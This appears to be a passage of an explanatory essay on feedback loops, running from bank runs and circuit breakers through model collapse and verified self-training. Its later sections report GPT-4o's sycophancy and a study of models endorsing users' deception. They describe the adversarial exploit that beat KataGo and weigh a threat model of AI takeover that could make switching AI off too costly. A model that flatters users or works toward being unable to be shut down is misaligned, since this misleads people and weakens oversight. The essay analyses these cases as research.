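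After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the government guaranteed all their deposits. The FDIC estimates that this cost it $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The guarantee did not formally cover other banks, and on the next business day customers withdrew another 23 percent of the deposits at First Republic, which failed in May. Large depositors may expect a rescue next time, which would make them less likely to run but also less careful about where they put their money.

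### A five-second pause and a failed trading halt

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when they dropped a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the regulators' explanation. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to target 9 percent of the market's recent trading volume. If 10,000 contracts had traded in the previous minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. Its first sales led other traders to pass contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

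At 2:45:28 an automatic system at CME, the exchange where the contracts trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group later testified that the contracts stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such system, kept falling. That is close to a direct comparison, but it comes from the company that ran the system. An advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short if major news caused the next crash (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

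China's trading halts failed to calm its stock market in January 2016. Under a rule that took effect that month, a 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* recounts that the market reached the 5 percent limit on two of the rule's first four days, and both times reached 7 percent within minutes of reopening. On the second of those days, trading lasted less than half an hour, and regulators then suspended the rule.

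*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how the prospect of a halt can hasten selling. Investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell, so some sell as prices approach the limit that triggers a halt. Their sales push prices closer to the limit, which gives others a reason to sell too. In American data from 2013 to 2020, prices were more volatile near a limit, as this model predicts. But a market near its limit has usually just received bad news, which could cause volatility without any halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts there failed to calm the market and delayed its adjustment to news.

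The United States had a better experience in March 2020, when the market fell by 7 percent on four days and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The market never reached the next limit, at 13 percent. The gap between the two limits was six points, compared with two in China, so investors had less reason to fear another halt as soon as trading resumed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, and rejects a 5 percent limit because earlier limits had been too tight. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the 2024 model, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of breaking down as it approached the limits and probably would have been fine without the halts.

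A different trigger might avoid some of the early selling. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, halts attract prices less if they depend on volatility instead of a fixed price. CME's system also had no single, well-known price limit. It paused trading when automatic sell orders were about to set each other off, and the five-second pause gave investors little reason to sell beforehand.

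### When does an interruption work?

An interruption has to take effect before the process has grown much. Isolating patients took effect early enough against SARS, as did the automatic trading pause in 2010, when no official could have decided in time. A measure also has to avoid rewarding people for acting before it takes effect.

The American banking crisis of 1933 shows how much the second condition matters. In February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks, and depositors elsewhere withdrew their money in case their own state did the same. Governors closed more banks, which alarmed more depositors. In March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, so nobody could gain by moving money to a bank that was still open. Officials let a bank reopen only after judging it sound, and within two weeks people had returned more than half of the cash they had withdrawn.

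Roosevelt's bank closure worked even though nobody had prepared it before the crisis, but thousands of banks had already failed by then. Preparing a measure in advance saves time, and it can prevent a run entirely if people know about the measure and trust it. But Chinese investors knew about their stock market trading halts in advance, and this probably made them sell sooner. A shareholder who waits through a halt may have to sell at a much lower price, while an insured depositor who waits will still get the full deposit back.

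## Which features separate the good outcomes from the bad, and how much can so few cases show?

In a comparison of twelve historical cases, an outside check was the only feature that every case that turned out well had at least in part and every case that turned out badly lacked. Weak coupling was the next best feature for separating the two groups. The result is fragile because it depends on which cases were included and on scores assigned when the outcomes were already known.

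### Twelve cases and seven features

The scores below are judgements made for this comparison, not findings from the literature, and someone who knows the cases well could dispute several of them. A plus means the feature is in the state that should go with less harm, a minus means the opposite, and ± means a mixture. A plus for coupling therefore means weak ties.

| Case and outcome | Cost feedback | Outside check | Early visibility | Speed margin | Coupling | Reversibility | Dependence on people |
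|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tools: good | + users can drop a bad hook | + a hook catches fish or it doesn't | + failure shows the same day | + people can try a design before others copy it | + a bad hook hurts one user | + users can switch back | + learners must be willing to practise |
| Cassava wasp: good | − farmers could not have stopped it | ± scientists tested it once, before release | + tests came before release | − wasps breed within weeks | + it attacks little besides the mealybug | − nobody could remove it | − it needs only mealybugs |
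| Oral polio vaccine: good | ± parents can refuse a dose but not contagion | ± laboratories trace outbreaks but not every mutation | ± paralysis is obvious but rare | + dangerous strains take a year or more to form | ± the virus can pass between communities | ± vaccination ends outbreaks but cannot cure paralysis | ± campaigns need willing parents, but the virus doesn't |
| Early farming: mixed | ± small groups could stop, large ones could not | ± harvests tested crops, not health | − health declined over generations | ± it spread slowly, but the harm was hard to notice | + a bad harvest was mostly local | − foraging could not feed the larger population | ± it needed labour more than health |
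| British industry: mixed | ± some workers gained the vote, enslaved people had no say | ± buyers tested goods, not working conditions | ± lost jobs were visible, warming was not | − towns grew faster than Parliament acted | − ruined weavers drove down wages in other trades | − carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | ± it needed little schooling at first |
| Railway mania: mixed | ± shareholders could sell, but others suffered in 1847 | − buyers took rising prices as proof of value | ± steep price rises are an uncertain warning | ± the boom lasted about two years | ± part-paid shares strained credit | ± companies dropped a third of the lines | ± it needed willing buyers, not informed ones |
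| Kuru: bad | ± adults could have stopped had they known the cause | − nobody tested the custom for safety | − symptoms took about 12 years | ± it spread slowly, but the cause stayed hidden | + deaths stayed within one region | ± people could end the custom but not cure the infected | − each death led to another funeral |
| Foot-binding: bad | − girls could not refuse | − families judged brides by the custom itself | + the injury was plain | + each round took a generation | − the marriage market tied families together | ± families could drop the custom but not undo the injury | − girls did not have to be healthy or willing |
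| Cane toad: bad | − those it harmed could not stop it | − scientists did not test its diet | + an entomologist warned while toads were few | + officials halted releases for some months | − fewer large lizards may have meant more feral cats | − nobody could remove it | − toads need no help from people |
| COVID-19: bad | ± people could avoid others but not stop the spread | − selection favoured spread, not mildness | − much of it spread before symptoms | − a round took five days | − full hospitals also harmed the uninfected | − it had reached the whole world | − hosts only had to be able to infect others |
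| SARS: bad | ± people could avoid others but not stop the spread | − selection favoured spread, not mildness | + patients fell ill before they were most infectious | + health workers had days to isolate them | ± travellers carried it to 30 countries | + health workers ended the outbreak | − hosts only had to be able to infect others |
| US housing bubble: bad | − laid-off workers had no say in the lending | − lenders relied on prices that their loans raised | ± fast-rising prices and credit gave an uncertain warning | ± the boom lasted years, but remedies were costly | − bank losses reached other firms | − debts remained after prices fell | ± it needed willing borrowers, not solvent ones |

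Rating the outcomes also takes judgement. The polio vaccine counts as good because it has prevented far more paralysis than it has caused. Farming, industry and the railway mania count as mixed because the gains and losses often fell on different people. SARS counts as bad, even though health workers contained it, because the disease benefited nobody.

### Speed, size and intention

Speed alone does not explain the outcomes, so this comparison uses seven features. COVID-19 and the cassava wasp both spread fast, but COVID-19 did great harm and the wasp helped farmers in 26 countries. Harmful processes can also be slow. Foot-binding lasted about a thousand years, and kuru took decades to kill most of its victims.

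Size doesn't separate the good outcomes from the bad either. Kuru struck a region of about 40,000 people, while the oral polio vaccine has protected children all over the world. But farming and industry changed more lives than anything else in the table, and their outcomes were mixed.

Good intentions were common in both groups. Scientists released both the wasp and the toad to protect crops, and parents bound their daughters' feet so the girls could marry. Someone wanted the benefit in every good case, so intention may help, but it isn't enough to ensure a good outcome.

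None of the three explanations easily accounts for the prickly pear moth, because the same insect, released for the same purpose, helped Australian farmers and harmed Florida's native cacti.

### Which features separate the cases

Pairing each of the three good cases with each of the six bad ones gives 18 pairs. For each feature, the next table shows the percentage of pairs in which the good case scored better, counting ties as half. A useless feature would score about 50%. The other columns repeat the calculation with one case removed, and the last shows the lowest and highest results from removing a single bad case.

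| Feature | All cases | Without tools | Without the wasp | Without the vaccine | Without one bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coupling | 86 | 83 | 83 | 92 | 83–97 |
| Dependence on people | 78 | 67 | 96 | 71 | 77–83 |
| Cost feedback | 67 | 50 | 88 | 63 | 63–70 |
| Early visibility | 64 | 58 | 58 | 75 | 57–70 |
| Reversibility | 61 | 46 | 79 | 58 | 57–70 |
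| Speed margin | 53 | 42 | 75 | 42 | 47–57 |

The outside check still separates the good outcomes from the bad when any one case is removed, and coupling holds up fairly well. Coupling clearly fails only on kuru, a disaster that stayed local, and its figure rises to 97 percent when kuru is excluded.

Cost feedback is more disappointing, because without useful tools it does no better than chance. The main reason is the wasp, which African farmers could not have recalled if it had proved harmful. They were safe because scientists had chosen an insect with a narrow diet. People may therefore not need the power to stop a process if somebody has tested it well enough beforehand, though they are then relying entirely on the test.

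Dependence on people also looks much better without the wasp, at 96 percent. Perhaps this feature matters mainly for processes that operate through human work and choices, in which case an insect is a poor test of it. But dropping cases because they don't fit can make almost any hypothesis look right.

Removing a mixed case changes none of these figures, since the pairs include no mixed cases, but reclassifying one can change them a lot. If British industry counted as good, the figure for coupling would fall from 86 to 73 percent. If the railway mania counted as good, the outside check would no longer separate the cases perfectly, because speculators had no independent test and still left thousands of miles of useful track.

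### Features that affect how bad things get

Kuru and SARS killed far fewer people than COVID-19, and did less total harm than foot-binding, the toad or the housing bubble. Both score better on coupling than the other four. On reversibility, they score better in seven of the eight pairs and tie in the other. These two features therefore seem related more to the size of a disaster than to whether one happens. But the scoring is partly circular, because coupling looks weaker when a disaster stayed small. Kuru was also small only in total, since it killed a large share of the women in some villages.

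Speed margin hardly separates the good outcomes from the bad, probably because speed multiplies whatever a process does. Fast spread increased both the wasp's benefit to farmers and the coronavirus's harm to patients. But when a process is harmful, the time available to respond matters a great deal, as the comparison of SARS with COVID-19 suggests and the reactor calculation confirms.

### What people could have known in advance

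People could usually have found out before a process began whether it had an outside check. In 1935, anyone could have asked the sugar scientists what the toads ate and learned that nobody had tested it. Laws and customs show who can refuse, so cost feedback and dependence on people were often knowable in advance too.

Coupling is harder to see, because each bank knows what it has lent but few people can add up all the loans, and companies can keep some obligations off their balance sheets. Reversibility was obvious for released animals but not for farming, because the first farmers could not have known that their descendants would be too numerous to return to foraging.

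Early visibility is the hardest feature to use as a warning, because nobody can tell in advance that a harm will be slow to appear. The Fore had no reason to suspect that a funeral could lead to a death 12 years later. Health workers can measure the speed margin of a new disease, but only after it has infected a few hundred people.

### How easily twelve cases fit a theory

A feature that perfectly separates the good outcomes from the bad is weaker evidence than it looks. If chance alone had determined which three of the nine good and bad cases turned out well, the probability that those three would rank highest on any given feature would be at most 1 in 84. With seven features to try, the probability that at least one would separate the cases perfectly could be as high as 1 in 12.

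Each of the twelve cases has a different set of scores, so a theory that combined the features freely could fit any of the 4,096 ways of labelling the cases good or bad. The cases are also not fully independent. COVID-19 and SARS are caused by related viruses and share several scores for the same reasons.

Scoring the cases with their outcomes already known is a bigger problem. An outside check is supposed to test every round, but the wasp gets partial credit for quarantine tests that scientists ran only before its release. If the wasp had destroyed native insects, those tests would probably look like negligence and earn a minus. The vaccine's partial credit is just as generous, because nobody can examine the virus each time it passes from child to child. If both were scored as a minus, the outside check's score would fall from 100 to 67 percent, level with cost feedback, and useful tools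 would be the only good case supporting it. The wasp's quarantine is counted twice, because it also earns credit under early visibility.

The table's cases were chosen because they are famous, and processes usually become famous for extreme results, so the table can't show how often runaway processes go wrong. Half of its cases ended badly, whereas fewer than one in ten established alien species are known to do harm. The study of introduced fish in the United States reduced both problems by including harmless fish and ignoring later evidence, but no comparable list of customs, technologies or booms exists.

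The surviving records are also incomplete. Owners and officials wrote down far more about the slave trade than enslaved people had the chance to. Groups that died out left no account of what killed them. Precautions also limit the evidence, because when inspectors turn away a harmless plant, nobody learns that it was harmless.

### The anthropic shadow

Disasters that would have left nobody to describe them are missing from every record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of such disasters when they rely on history.

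Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like this. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and on 50 of the other 500 people survive one. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to study the past, and only 50 of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their record. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, the risk is higher than the record suggests by a factor of

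(1 − P + PQ) / Q

where P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an argument about particle accelerators. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that accelerators would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years and the Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues say the Earth's survival is not reassuring, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They think the bias matters less where there is evidence from beyond the Earth. For example, astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly instead of counting old craters.

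Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose the record covers n periods and contains k eruptions, all of which people survived. For a given order of events, the chance of such a history is

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

If Q is known, the last term doesn't depend on P, so it does not affect the estimate of P. The rest is the formula for getting k heads in n coin tosses, so the best estimate of P is k/n, the frequency in the record.

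Suppose a record shows one eruption in 11 periods, the chance of surviving each eruption is again 10 percent, and the risk of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower risk. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions, which is why, among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher risk. But the two pieces of evidence together still favour the lower risk by about 70 to one.

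Thomas also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where her people face no risk of extinction. Jill would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she can estimate the risk from the frequency of eruptions. A person on Earth has the same evidence and should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point by replacing extinction with a catastrophe that can permanently turn the sky green. People under a blue sky would have no special reason to distrust their records.

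The reply depends on the principle that people should normally match their beliefs to known chances. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends this principle at length. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence conflict with it, and Thomas expects the point to remain controversial. Still, the principle is easier to accept than the alternative, in which an ordinary estimate from coin tosses could change because the tosses affect how many people will ever live.

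If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence about old dangers. If natural hazards had carried a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping out our species each year, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million. But this evidence covers only dangers that were present throughout that time. A ten-year-old technology has only a ten-year record, and Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally a poor guide to man-made hazards.

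Ordinary survivorship bias is also a problem. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already lived to 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the evidence would be strong. Long-lived societies with good records are more like the 100-year-olds than the randomly chosen young people.

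### Which past cases does AI belong with?

Applying this history to AI requires deciding which cases AI resembles, and that choice can matter more than the facts about any of them. Suppose serious harm followed in 10 percent of the cases in one group and 90 percent in another. Two people who agree about every case could still disagree about AI. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI belongs with the safer group would put the chance of harm at 18 percent, while someone who thinks the two groups equally likely would put it at 50 percent.

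In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. General-purpose technologies like these change society only after people have turned an invention into products and businesses have adopted them, which usually takes decades. On this view, the speed margin is good because people have plenty of time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies caused, such as greater inequality.

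Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improving AI would not change their conclusion, because many limits on AI lie outside the system, where better design cannot remove them. An AI system might design a promising drug in an hour, but the drug would still need a clinical trial. The argument is strongest where laws or physical experiments limit the speed of progress, and weaker where a company can start using a new system on its own computers the same day.

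*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison with past technologies but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that farming damaged people's health for about ten thousand years, and industry harmed most of those directly affected for about a hundred, before later generations gained. Vaccines and sanitation helped people from the start, and the essay suggests this is because they do good directly. Technologies that change production or coordination tend to help powerful people first. The essay also warns that AI's early benefits prove little, since farming provided more food at first, and industry provided jobs and cheap goods.

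The evidence on farming and industry supports a milder version of this claim. Europeans' health seems to have recovered within about 6,000 years of the start of farming, and British workers' wages stagnated instead of collapsing. Workers gained little from decades of growth, but that doesn't show that most people were worse off than before.

The essay describes its choice of examples with unusual candor. Farming and industry inspired the argument, so they cannot also be used to test it. To find other examples, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and then for their near-term effects. The answer left out the harms, so the author asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people first affected, and ChatGPT gave one for all five. That question would produce a case against almost anything. The essay gives odds of only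 two to one that, if AI leads to a good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a clearly harmful period first.

Others reject the comparison with tools and compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species or society. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists cases such as humans' dominance over other animals, the British colonisation of Australia, and the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Cortés had a small force but won over peoples who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro had a few hundred men and exploited a civil war in an empire already weakened by disease. In such cases those harmed could not stop or undo the process, and the newcomers often had little need for them to be healthy or willing.

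The list shows that such takeovers can happen, but not how often, because it contains only cases chosen to illustrate a danger. It leaves out newcomers whom the locals drove off or absorbed. Superintelligent AI would also differ from the Spaniards because people would build and train it, giving them chances to shape or test it that the Aztecs never had. But it might have a far larger advantage than Cortés did.

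The past has been a poor guide to how capable AI would become. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams is still sceptical that AI will transform the world within a few years, but he thinks no argument for doubting it is conclusive.

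Effects on society have been harder to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described how AI would develop up to 2026. His technical predictions were strikingly accurate, but he has acknowledged that his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong. So being right about AI's abilities does not show that a forecaster knows which group of past cases its effects will resemble.

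The comparisons differ most on whether harm leads to correction and whether the process depends on people. Engineers can shut down a power station that goes wrong, and a power company needs customers who can pay. After their defeat, the Aztecs had no such leverage over the Spaniards. An AI system could start out like the power station and become more like the Spaniards if people came to rely on it so heavily that switching it off would do them too much harm.

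## When does training AI on its own output improve it, and when does it degrade it?

Training an AI model on its own output can greatly improve it if a reliable test discards the mistakes, but tends to degrade it if nothing screens the output and no other data remain. Researchers can run the same loop with and without the test, so these experiments are better evidence about outside checks than twelve historical cases scored in hindsight. However, most of the experiments use small models, and they measure accuracy rather than effects on people.

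### How rare cases disappear

Language models learn to predict text by training on huge collections of examples, many of them from the web. As people publish more model-written text, later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens if this continues unchecked. They describe a process called model collapse, in which the model first loses rare cases, and later its output loses most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data.

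Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model generates 1,000 documents to train the next. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the first model's documents mentions the disease. If that happens, the disease is missing from the training data of every later model. After ten rounds, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 84 percent. For a disease that starts in one document in 100, the chance is about 18 percent, and for one that starts in one in ten, it is close to zero.

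Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model from Meta on a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text that the previous one had written. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, was 34 for the model trained on real articles and 20 to 28 points higher in later generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

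### Keeping the old data

New text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed how much difference this makes, using linear regression, which fits a formula to noisy measurements. The first round uses T real measurements. The fitted formula then generates T artificial ones with fresh noise, the next round fits a new formula to those, and so on. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that if each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after n rounds is

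E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of inputs in the formula. If each batch joins the earlier ones instead, the error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Batch i makes up only 1/i of all the data, so its noise shifts the formula by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms, shown in brackets, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

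Errors in the table are multiples of the first round's error. In the middle column, each round discards the old data but generates as many artificial measurements as the accumulating version has in total.

| Rounds | Replace old data | Replace old data with a growing artificial set | Add to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

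A larger artificial set slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Keeping the original measurements does.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in small language models trained on children's stories. Test error rose when model-generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to them. With pictures of faces, however, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much larger models, had written the original stories in the language experiment, so the data that protected the small models came from outside their own training loop but not from people.

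In the regression, adding model output to the old data limits the damage, but later models are never better than the first. Improvement requires new information, either from more outside data or from a test that distinguishes good output from bad.

### How much outside data is enough?

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a loop in which every new batch mixes real and artificial data and the model cannot tell them apart, as is often the case on the web. The model estimates the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. With any fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the true values. They also converge if the share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

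The error in the estimated centre can shrink very slowly when most of each batch is artificial. If less than half is artificial, halving the squared error eventually takes about twice as much data, as it does with real data alone. If 90 percent is artificial, the same model implies that it takes about 32 times as much.

Other results sound far more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more training data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns about small proportions. The results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from. In the pessimistic proof, the source has flaws that remain however much data the model is trained on. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the source is the latest model, which becomes more accurate as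 real data arrive. "Collapse" also means a standstill in the proof but a lasting departure from the truth in Turgeman and Tirer's work.

Collapse therefore looks avoidable as long as some outside data keep coming in. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically. Unfiltered synthetic data can still slow a model's progress, and performance is most likely to get worse on rare cases.

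### Adding a check

AI developers often filter a model's output before training on it, using people, grammar checkers or other models. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic problems. One model generated 10 million examples, 50 times as many as it had learned from. A new model trained on unfiltered examples did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier selected the examples, the new model's accuracy nearly doubled. On a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect, a verifier at about 0.6 was enough for the new model to overtake the first.

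Filtered synthetic data can be better than human data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic examples outperformed the full human-written set in some settings.

The verifier provides the new information, so its mistakes matter. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that repeated filtering and retraining makes a model converge to the verifier's estimates. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier judges examples as if it were 9, and a model trained on too little data starts at 14. Each round moves the model closer to 9, so it improves until it reaches 10 and then gets slightly worse. A model that started at 10.5 would end up further from the truth than it started. With a stricter verifier, the model would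 still end up at 9, but at a different speed.

Yi and colleagues also trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own filtered images. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a verifier changes where collapse happens instead of eliminating it, because the model eventually inherits the verifier's errors. Using a verifier is still a large improvement if its errors are small, and people can measure them by testing it on new cases.

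### Self-play

Games have a nearly perfect verifier, because the rules determine who wins. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM had a backgammon program learn by playing against itself, and within a few years it was close to the level of the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and the rules of Go. Over three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. During training, a new version replaced the best previous one only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games.

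AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games. Like the model that ended up writing about jackrabbits, it trained only on its own output. But a bad Go move tends to lose games even if both players rate it as good, and training then makes the move less likely.

But self-play tests a program only in the kinds of positions it reaches. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their opponent won more than 97 percent of its games, mostly by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. It was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. One strong amateur learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. The weakness had survived millions of games of self-play because the program rarely exploited it against itself.

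### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the previous ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind used this check to train its AlphaProof system. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, and it trained on the proofs that passed so that it could find harder proofs. Lean rejected wrong proofs, however convincing they looked, which kept them out of the training data.

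AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a proof checked in Lean. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

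The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. An outside check is meant to stop errors from spreading like this. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean's value, since 55 percent of the papers had none and a single error could easily have landed among them by chance. The stronger reason to trust Lean is that it would have rejected the faulty step.

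Lean checks the proof of the statement it is given, but someone has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and Lean would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. For example, "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no such number exists.

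In the October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but readers who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might still assume that a computer had checked the main result.

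Checking the statement can be hard work. Another company's AI used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof took up thousands of pages. To be sure the Lean statement is right, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports never having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of those for the rarest groups. The proof is strong evidence that the definitions are correct, because wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false.

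### When the check is approval

Chatbots also learn from their own output. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, people or other models rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. If the ratings measure whether users like an answer, the model can learn to flatter users, which is called sycophancy.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

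OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each shift 20 percent of the weight to approval would therefore favor the honest answer when tested separately, but the flattering one when combined.

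OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was hardly an independent check, because it largely measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

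OpenAI could easily reverse the mistake because it still had the previous version and controlled the servers. A milder change would have been harder to notice, and any change would have been harder to undo in a model that people had already downloaded.

Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond one update. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, but users' preference for flattery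 is a lasting problem for anyone who trains models on user approval.

### A check protects only what it measures

Across these loops, models improved at what the check rewarded, and their failures were in things it didn't cover. KataGo learned to win ordinary games but not the strange ones its attackers created. Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. Thumbs-up ratings measured how users felt about an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it was true or good for them.

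This evidence supports the idea that outside checks explain why some loops accumulate errors and others remove them. It is weaker evidence that such checks lead to good outcomes for people. For example, a program that tests whether a cyberattack succeeds is also a reliable check, but training a model to pass it would produce a better attacker.

Games and formal proofs are also unusually easy to test. A computer can score a finished game instantly and check most proofs far faster than a person could. For most other work, including AI safety research, nobody has a test that is as fast and as hard to fool.

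## How strong is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the best available calculation suggests that the acceleration could not yet sustain itself without more people and computing power. The calculation depends on several rough guesses, and a few plausible changes to them reverse the answer.

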